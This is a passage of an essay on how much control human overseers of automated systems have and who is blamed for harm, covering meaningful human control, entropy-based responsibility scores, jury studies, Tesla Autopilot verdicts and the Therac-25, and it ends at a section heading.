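High agreement can make a bad system look accurate. Suppose nH Predict projects that a patient will need 17 days, her doctor thinks she needs 25, and an employee with a 1 percent target ends the payments on day 17. If her family cannot afford to pay, she goes home. The record then shows that her projected and actual stays were both 17 days, so the prediction looks perfect.

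## How to tell how much control a person had

A low override rate doesn't by itself show how much control a reviewer had, because the reviewer may have rarely needed to override the system or rarely been able to. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by defining what real control requires, and engineers by calculating how much the person contributed to the outcome. Accident investigators often ask the simpler question of what a competent person could have done in the same position.

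### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but the term had no detailed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one that would also cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little. Her whole job may be to push a button when a light goes on, or she may influence one part of a process when another part matters more.

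Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. They describe an image classifier that correctly distinguished photos of wolves from photos of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

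At the bank, the relevant reason to freeze an account is evidence of fraud. When the bank's software records one transfer twice, the fraud model reacts to the error, however honest the customer is. Tracking applies to the model and the reviewer together, so they could still satisfy it if she reliably caught such errors, but she can't do that with 96 seconds and no original record to check.

The reasons a system follows may also belong to designers, managers or lawmakers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can perfectly follow the reasons of the people closest to it and still fail to follow those of people further away. When the reviewer clicks "freeze", the account freezes as she intended, but this may not serve the bank's wider aim of stopping fraud without harming honest customers.

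*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. Responsibility can also trace back to someone other than the person at the controls. A pilot should check before a flight that the plane's collision-avoidance system will let him do his job, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors. If they failed and he was not at fault, the responsibility may trace back to them.

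The bank reviewer does not meet this condition, because she does not know how the model reaches its scores and cannot change it. Naming someone more senior would not necessarily help, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it also fails tracing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. The reviewer's click does not make her an overseer in this sense, because a person who approves every decision without genuine judgement does not qualify.

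Tracking and tracing can show that an arrangement is out of human control, but they do not measure how much control a particular person in it had. Suppose the manager who set the threshold understands the model well, knows that reviewers get 96 seconds, and accepts that he must answer for the results. The bank now has the one suitable person that tracing requires, but the reviewer has no more control than before.

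The standard is also hard to apply. Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the standard still gives too little explicit guidance for practice and that interpretations of it have diverged. Calvert and colleagues have proposed scoring how far each person involved with an automated driving system can exert meaningful control. That would be closer to what the reviewer needs, because it assesses each person separately.

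### Measuring a person's influence

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a more general score in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It measures what they call causal responsibility, the human's unique share in determining what the combined system of human and automation does. This is closer to influence than to moral or legal responsibility.

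The score depends on *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and one that lands heads 95 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. In general, the entropy of an outcome X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible result.

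Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁...Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The slash inside the brackets means "given".

| Symbol | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The action finally carried out | Freeze or release |
| Y₁...Yₘ | The m measurements the automated system takes in | Transfers, dates, places |
| Yₐ | The system's analysis, as a probability for each possible situation | The probability of fraud |
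| Yₛ | The action the system selects | The recommendation |
| H(Z) | The uncertainty about the final action | How hard it is to guess whether an account will end up frozen |
| H(Z/Y₁...Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) | The uncertainty left for someone who knows everything on the automated side | How hard it still is to guess after seeing the recommendation and what produced it |

The model attributes to the person any uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's output is known. The score is 0 if the output always determines the final action and 1 if it doesn't help predict the action at all.

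For a reviewer who receives a single recommendation, Y, and whose choice, X, the bank always carries out, the formula reduces to

Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the choice taken together.

Suppose the fraud model recommends freezing half of the 300 accounts, and the reviewer overrides 5 percent of its freeze recommendations and 5 percent of its release recommendations. Half the accounts still end up frozen, so H(X) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict her choice 95 percent of the time, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the 95 percent coin. Her score is therefore about 29 percent. The second version of the formula gives the same answer. She and the model agree on a freeze for 47.5 percent of accounts and on a release for another 47.5 percent, and each kind of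 override makes up 2.5 percent. The joint entropy is about 1.29 bits, and subtracting 1 bit for the recommendation leaves 0.29. If she overrides only 1 percent of each kind of recommendation, her score falls to about 8 percent.

The score is useful mainly for comparisons. If the bank doubled her queue and her score dropped from 29 to 8 percent, somebody ought to find out whether the model had improved or she had stopped checking. A score of 29 percent does not mean that she decided 29 percent of the accounts, since she changed only 15 out of 300, or 5 percent. It also does not mean that she deserves 29 percent of the blame when something goes wrong.

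Douer and Meyer also use the formula to predict, before anyone uses the system, how much influence a person will have. In their main example, an autonomous weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and an operator with some information of her own makes the final decision. They assume that she is perfectly rational and knows how good the weapon is. Her predicted responsibility falls below 20 percent if the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good.

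This happens even though the operator can override every recommendation. If she is rational and knows that the machine is much better than she is, she will nearly always agree with it. Her influence increases if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. In one example with a superior machine, a large disagreement raises her share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, because she no longer trusts the machine to make the trade-off she wants.

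### Experiments with a quality-control task

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether real people behave this way. They asked 60 students to play quality inspectors at a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a computer aid's verdict. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

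The lengths overlapped heavily for half the students, which made the task hard, and overlapped less for the other half. Every student did 100 trials with an aid that was right 69 percent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 percent. Douer and Meyer then compared the responsibility the model predicted for a perfectly rational person, the responsibility they calculated from the students' actual choices, and the students' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had contributed.

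| Student's own ability | Accuracy of the aid | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The results largely matched the predictions. Students had less influence when the aid was better and more when they themselves were better. The big exception is in the second row, where students with poor information should have left almost everything to a good aid but kept nearly half the influence. As a result, they made worse decisions than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability.

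A second experiment gave 30 other students the difficult version of the task and two good aids. One aid weighed mistakes the same way the students' scoring did. The other was biased so strongly toward catching defects that it also flagged 65 percent of intact items. With the first aid, the model predicted responsibility of 12 percent, and the measured figure was 43 percent. With the second, the prediction was 73 percent and the measured figure 85 percent. The students again felt the difference, rating their contribution at 2.3 with the first aid and 4.2 with the second.

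Across the six combinations of student and aid in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility correlated at 0.98, and measured and felt responsibility at 0.94. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each compares only six averages. The model also ranked the situations well but got some of the amounts wrong, predicting 12 percent in cases where the students' measured responsibility was over 40 percent.

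The students' sense of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed. A person's account of how much control she had is useful evidence, but it may partly reflect her opinion of the machine.

The bank reviewer works under much worse conditions than these students did. The students could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds, learned after every trial whether they had been right, and were not penalized merely for disagreeing with the light. The experiments test the model where people have time, feedback and power. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control-room operator, but describes the work as an initial step and a proof of concept.

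### Scoring a single decision

An average over hundreds of decisions is little help to a customer who wants to know about one frozen account. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the average for repeated tasks and add two measures for a single past event. These estimate how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how reasonable the person's decision was, given what they knew.

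Their worked example applies easily to the bank. Suppose one in five accounts in the queue is fraudulent. The model marks an account as fraud, and given its usual error rates, that alone would make the probability of fraud 72 percent. But the reviewer has found strong evidence that the customer is honest, which alone would make the probability 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent. She releases the account, and it turns out to be fraudulent.

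The first measure compares that 8 percent with what each source alone would have implied. Since 8 percent is much closer to her 1 percent than to the model's 72 percent, 79 percent of the information came from her, even though the model is generally better at spotting fraud.

The second measure weighs the harm each possible mistake would do. In the example, missing a fraud does twice as much harm as freezing an honest account, but with only an 8 percent chance of fraud, releasing the account is clearly the better choice. Her decision to release it gets the maximum score of 1, meaning that it was entirely reasonable. A good measure of control should be able to show both that she contributed most of the information behind a harmful mistake and that she made the right decision.

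The reasonableness score has a technical weakness, however. It equals e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's, so it depends on the units used for costs and benefits. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, two options are nearly equal and the slightly worse one scores 78 percent. If the analyst switched to units a tenth the size, every cost and benefit would be multiplied by ten and the same choice would score about 9 percent.

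Douer and Meyer's score also depends on the values that the person herself attaches to each outcome. If the bank cuts her bonus for overrides, she could freeze an account she knows is innocent and get a high score, because the freeze was reasonable for her. An analyst who used the customer's values instead would reach a very different result.

Douer and Meyer suggest applying these measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. By their account, the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends partly on how often such warnings were false. Douer and Meyer do not carry out the calculation, which would require the system's error rates and an estimate of how well employees could detect fraud without it.

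### Where the score goes wrong

The average score rises whenever a person's choices become harder to predict from the machine's recommendations, whether the reasons are good or bad. A reviewer who decided every account by coin toss would score 100 percent, the highest possible. If she reversed every recommendation, she would change the outcome for all 300 customers but score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her choice perfectly.

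A careful reviewer can also score 0. If she reads every file and agrees with the model each time, she gets the same score as someone who clicks without looking, because the formula measures only what a person adds to the machine's output. Reaching the same answer independently doesn't count. The score also doesn't explain why a person's override rate is low. Three overrides in 300, spread about evenly between freezes and releases, score about 8 percent whatever the reason for them.

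The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently, and that the analyst knows how often each kind of result occurs. Neither assumption held for the physicians whose AI system got worse while they were using it. Averaging over the whole experiment would have combined blocks in which the AI was mostly right with one in which it was always wrong. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating the score at different times, or using only data from stable periods, but a person's control often matters most when a system becomes unstable.

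The model leaves out time as well. Douer and Meyer show that an operator who has to approve each attack can get the same score as one who can only stop attacks that would otherwise go ahead, because the same information flows between operator and machine. But if they have only half a second, the first operator can prevent an attack by doing nothing, while the second has to react. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the omission and want later versions to include decision time.

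### What would a competent person have done?

Another approach is to imagine the event with something changed. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model of this kind, which gives a person a responsibility score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for her choice to determine the outcome. If the reviewer can release an account alone, N is 0 and her score is 1. If a supervisor must also sign and would have refused, N is 1 and her score is 1/2. This score accounts for a lack of power, which the entropy score can miss. But a reviewer with a working release button would score 1 even if she had only 96 seconds to decide and was working from a false record.

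In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) ask whether a human deciding alone would have made the same mistake. They consider an AI system that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If a human alone would have got the case right, they call the mistake avoidable and attribute it to the AI system and whoever designed the flagging. If a human alone would also have got it wrong, they call the mistake inevitable, and they hold the human who decided the case responsible if the system had flagged it.

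That last rule seems wrong as a guide to control, since it assigns the person exactly the mistakes she would have made anyway. The answer also depends on how much time we imagine a person having without the model. Before the bank bought its model, an analyst took as long as each account needed and might have discovered that the second transfer never happened, so by that standard the wrongful freeze was avoidable. Someone with no model and only 96 seconds would probably have frozen the account too.

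A better test for the reviewer is whether another competent person, with the same information, time and working conditions, would have changed the outcome. The bank could give 20 experienced reviewers the same day's queue, with the wrongly frozen account somewhere in it, and the same screen, quota and penalties. If 18 of them released the account, the original reviewer missed a real chance to prevent the harm, but if only one did, she had very little control over it.

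The bank could then change one condition at a time. Suppose four of the 20 reviewers release the account when they have ten minutes, and 17 do when they have 96 seconds but also a link to the payment network's record. Then the reviewer mainly lacked information. If instead 17 had recognised the mistake under the original conditions but only two had dared to release the account, she lacked power. So the bank would have to ask the reviewers what they thought as well as record what they did.

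The volunteers would need to work through the whole queue of 300 accounts. A volunteer who saw only the disputed account could give it all her attention and would probably catch the error, but the original reviewer had to divide her time among all 300 without knowing which one needed it. A shorter trial would therefore overstate how much control the original reviewer had. Telling the volunteers what had gone wrong would have the same effect. Even if they aren't told, they may be unusually alert because they know they are in a trial.

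Investigators also have to decide which conditions belong to the job and which to the person. In the Tempe case, they considered what an attentive operator could have done with the same car, road and software. If they had assumed the same distraction too, they would have concluded that nobody could have prevented the crash. Training is harder to classify. A competent operator with only the training that Three Mile Island provided might well have cut the emergency water, while a better-trained one might have left it on. Comparing both with the real operators would help to separate the operators' own mistakes from failures in the training the plant provided.

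The test is too expensive to run for every bounced rent payment, and some emergencies are impossible to recreate. A poor recreation can also give misleading results, as happened when Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out the failed sensor and its alarms.

Even an accurate trial keeps the reviewer's quota fixed, because she had no say in it. The manager who set the quota needs a separate test, which is whether a competent manager with the same information would have chosen 300 accounts a day. He would probably fail if the bank had already found that its reviewers missed most errors when they had 96 seconds per account.

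## Who gets blamed after the harm

Most people who judge an accident don't have results like those of such a trial. They read a news story or sit on a jury, and they divide the blame using whatever facts they learn there.

### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver deserved blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

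When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was the human or the machine. But sometimes both failed, for example when the machine did not steer away from the pedestrian and the human did not correct it. In these cases the human got more blame in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
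| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when it had a human overseer, much as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. In the first study, the machine's blame score for the same mistake was 68 when both drivers were machines and 57 when it was the main driver with a human backup. In the second, a fully automated car scored about 76, while a car with a human monitoring it scored about 60.

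However, the effect may be small among the general public. The gap was just 2.6 points in the fifth study, the only one with a nationally representative sample. The human in these stories also had time to steer away. Awad and colleagues did not test a driver who gets 0.2 seconds of warning, so their results do not show that people blame drivers who had no chance to act.

They don't settle why people blame the machine less. People may find a person's voluntary act a better explanation of a death than a physical cause, and see the car as closer to a physical cause. They worry that juries would be too lenient with carmakers.

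### How responsible the overseer feels

People in the reviewer's position also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after an alarm sounded, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

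One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available, except on the tenth flight, when every action led to a crash.

The people with one action made the best decisions, because the AI system had already found the right answer for them. They also felt less morally responsible than every other group, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, so two options were apparently enough to make people feel that the decision was theirs.

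Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so a person with six available actions had no more control over it than a person with one. The people with several actions may have felt more responsible because having options makes people feel answerable, even if none would have worked. But they had also made more mistakes on the first nine flights, and may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered.

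When people felt less responsible, they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible to make up for it. Faas and colleagues are less clear about the AI system. They report no change in how responsible people held it in their abstract, but a significant difference between people with one action and people with six in their results.

Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this option was probably a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. They warn that designers may be tempted to add such choices to make oversight look real. The bank could create one by leaving a release button on the reviewer's screen and penalising her for using it.

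Feeling responsible could then harm her. Elish suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A reviewer who thinks she froze the account through carelessness is less likely to object when the bank blames her for it.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Doctors face a harder version of this problem, because a patient's lawyer can show a jury what the AI system recommended. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, 1,334 members of the public read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI, while others read that an AI system had either missed the condition too or found it.

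Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports some results from the brain bleed case. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and half did when the AI system had also missed the bleed. The researchers concluded that jurors would judge a radiologist more harshly if the AI system had found the abnormality and she had disagreed.

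The AI system's answer is relevant evidence because a warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are false. If a system flags 100 scans and 50 of them show no bleed, a radiologist who rejects a flag is disagreeing with a system whose flags are wrong half the time. Jurors who know only that the system was right about this patient may think she ignored an expert.

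AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling some participants the AI system's error rates made them less harsh on the radiologist. A hospital that wants to protect its doctors should therefore record how often the system is wrong, which it also needs to know to use the system well.

A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked while keeping the AI system's answer the same. In the story, the AI system correctly flagged a scan, but the radiologist missed the bleed. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered permanent brain damage. According to Penn State, participants were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI system flagged it, than if she had read it twice.

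"Almost 50 percent more likely" is a relative figure. If 50 of every 100 jurors had sided with the patient after two readings, nearly 75 would have done so after one. That is a large difference, given that the radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both cases.

Jurors may reasonably think that someone who looked twice took more care. But a hospital could have radiologists read each scan twice because it looks better in court, without checking whether this catches more bleeds. If the first reading comes before the AI system's answer, the procedure resembles cognitive forcing, which did not help the 48 physicians whose AI system was failing. A second reading also takes time, which a radiologist with a full list of patients may not have.

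### Clinicians as liability sinks

In 2024 Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and his colleagues warned that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI, meaning that a doctor who uses an AI system may bear the legal consequences of its mistakes as well as her own. Elish had earlier used the phrase "liability sponges" for human operators.

The argument starts from the usual legal picture, in which the AI system gives advice and the doctor decides. The patient can argue that the doctor should have used her own judgement if she follows advice that turns out to be wrong, or that she ignored a warning if she rejects advice that turns out to be right. The mock jurors' responses gave some support to both arguments. Half of them sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI system had both missed the bleed, and they were harsher on the radiologist when only she had missed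 it.

The two risks are not equal, though, which gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose a radiologist is nearly sure that a flagged scan is clear. If she agrees with the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary second scan but probably won't sue. If she rejects the flag and is wrong, she could face jurors like those in the experiment. Both experiments involved missed diagnoses, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient.

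Suing the AI system's developer is usually harder than suing the doctor. A patient may need technical evidence about how the software failed, while the doctor's name is already in the medical record. The developer's contract with the hospital may also limit what the developer has to pay, or require a clinician to check every output. Such a contract does not normally stop a patient from suing the developer, but it can stop the hospital from recovering its costs, and the developer can cite it to argue that checking was the doctor's job.

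It is unclear how much of this burden falls on individual doctors. A hospital or insurer often pays the damages, so a doctor may suffer more from the accusation and the years of litigation than from any financial loss. Doctors also have more control than the bank reviewer. The radiologist whom Lee and colleagues interviewed still made the final decision, and when a bleed is visible on the scan, a radiologist has a fair chance to catch it. The experiments do not show how jurors would divide fault between doctor and developer, because in both stories the patient blamed the radiologist.

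### Two Tesla crashes in court

Courts have had to judge drivers who crashed while using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to watch the road. The cases over two crashes in 2019 ended very differently.

In December of that year, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the data showed nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. In 2023 Riad pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. As in the Uber case in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge the company.

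The criminal court could not assign Tesla part of the blame because it was deciding only whether the one defendant was guilty. He pleaded no contest, so no jury heard the evidence about how Autopilot had contributed.

A civil jury in Florida did hear such evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

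McGee's words were damaging. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes him telling the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, although Autopilot's cruise control would have held the car to 45 on that road. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet and that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. Judged by what a competent driver could have done, he had ample control.

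But Tesla also controlled several things that mattered. The manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on a two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but didn't sound an alarm or brake for them. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, which was little help because McGee was looking for his phone on the floor.

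Tesla's data also showed that McGee was habitually inattentive while using Autopilot. His car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for this in three months. He had learned that he could resume using Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. According to the court's order, Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

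Tesla had aired a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid hitting a parked car. As Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Judge Beth Bloom relied partly on that testimony when she ruled before the trial that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible.

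In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts the damages for Benavides' parents at $59 million, and Tesla (2025) puts Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla has to pay only its own share of these, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant:

| | Benavides' family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole harm | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
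| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| What Tesla owes | | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 percent of the fault would come to about $86 million, but the verdict did not make him pay it because he had already settled with the victims. A share of fault can therefore be a poor guide to who pays. The jury thought McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct.

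Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It warned that such verdicts would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because they may embolden a few reckless drivers. The point about 2019 technology is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the car should have braked for a vehicle parked off the road, but a weaker one to the complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer on roads where its own manual told them not to.

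Even so, blocking Autosteer there would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone. He might have kept his eyes on the road if he had known that the car was not steering itself, but one of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that nobody could know whether he would have.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would be about $128 million.

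In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

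The Florida jurors held the carmaker partly responsible, although Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would let carmakers off. They blamed McGee, the driver, more, but his driving was bad enough to explain that without any psychological bias. One verdict is also weak evidence about juries in general, especially because lawsuits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled, as Fortune (2025) noted before the trial.

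### Why the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame

Most of the blame for the Therac-25 radiation accidents, by contrast, went to the machine's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993. In March 1986, a technician in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays when she wanted an electron beam, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display also indicated an underdose, so she pressed a key to continue and gave the patient a second overdose.

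AECL told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks later the same technician made and corrected the same slip, with the same result for another patient. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then repeated the keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. After that, AECL could hardly claim that the technician had simply made a mistake.

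Elish says the technicians escaped blame because disclosure was slow, they could not have known about the fault, and the machine did not perform as designed. All three were true in the Therac-25 case, so that case alone cannot show which mattered.

There is some evidence that a delay in assigning blame helps the operator. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming "human error". Within about a week of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault. Investigators had studied the Therac-25 before the public heard about its accidents. But the final report on Air France Flight 447 came three years after the crash, and American news outlets still concentrated on the pilots. A delay probably helps the operator only if somebody uses it to examine the product.

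Elish's second explanation accounts well for the technicians escaping blame, but not for AECL receiving it. A manufacturer can share the blame even when the operator could have known better, as Tesla did in Florida. An operator can also still be blamed for a fault they could not have known about. The sub-postmasters who used Horizon could not see its bugs either, and the Post Office prosecuted them for years.

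The third explanation probably matters more in the press than in court. A machine that does something its designers never intended makes an easy headline. Under product liability law, a design can be defective even if the machine does exactly what its designers intended and so seems blameless. Before the Florida trial, Judge Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had manufactured McGee's car defectively, but she let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

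Horizon fits all three of Elish's explanations about as well as the Therac-25 does. An important difference is that the sub-postmasters lacked Hager's access to the evidence. He had the machine in his own hospital and a technician who remembered what she had typed, and he did not work for AECL.

Who gets blamed also depends on who is looking for someone to blame. The Therac-25 patients and the Florida victims had good reason to pursue the manufacturers, which could pay and whose products had hurt them. The Post Office, by contrast, wanted its missing money back from the person behind the counter.

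The bank reviewer's position is closer to a sub-postmaster's. To make her case as Hager did, she would need a test copy of the fraud model to show that the customer's transfer triggers a freeze only when it is entered twice. But the bank owns the model and the records, and has little reason to give her a copy.

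## When it is fair to hold someone accountable without control

Suppose the bank reviewer did get a test copy of the fraud model and showed that the duplicated transfer had caused the freeze. The bank could still reply that her name is on the decision and that answering for it is her job. Whether this is fair depends on whether the bank wants to blame her, have her explain what happened, or make her pay compensation.

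### The argument from control

The case against blaming her is short:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, enough about what she was doing.
2. The reviewer lacked the control or the knowledge.
3. So it is unfair to blame her for the harm.

The first premise is widely shared. Matthias (2004), whose paper *The responsibility gap* started the debate about AI and responsibility, holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Faas and colleagues apply similar conditions to people who oversee AI systems. To be responsible for a drone crash, an overseer must have contributed to it and must understand why it happened and how someone could have prevented it.

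Knowledge here means knowing more than which button one is pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* discusses a man who presses a button that starts a treadmill with a woman on it. On the usual view, he is blameworthy only if he knows that pressing it will make her fall or is to blame for not knowing. The bank reviewer knows that she is freezing an account, but not that its owner is honest.

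The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to blame her has to reject one of them.

### Bad luck

People often seem to reject the first premise in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in his path. Most people would blame him more, even though the drivers differ only in where the child was. Philosophers use the term *moral luck* because we judge people partly for things outside their control, and sometimes seem right to do so.

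The same thing could happen at the bank if two reviewers click through their queues without reading anything. One queue happens to contain no mistakes, and the other contains the account with the duplicated transfer. The bank will probably discipline only the reviewer who had that account.

But both drivers could have had their brakes checked, and both reviewers could have read at least some of their files. Luck determined how much harm their carelessness did. A bad outcome may justify blaming a careless person more, but it doesn't justify blaming a careful one. The same encyclopedia entry describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom hits a dog that runs into the road. We are reluctant to blame him more than the other driver. A reviewer who does everything she can in 96 seconds and still freezes an honest customer's account is in a similar position to the driver who hit the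 dog.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1979 that luck also affects the situations people face, the characters they have and the causes behind their choices. If blame required control over all of these, nobody would deserve it.

One response is to weaken the first premise, so that blame requires a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm rather than control over everything that led to it, including one's upbringing. The reviewer's complaint against the bank still holds, because she wanted ten minutes and a correct record of the transfers, which a reasonable opportunity would have included.

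### Accepting an impossible job

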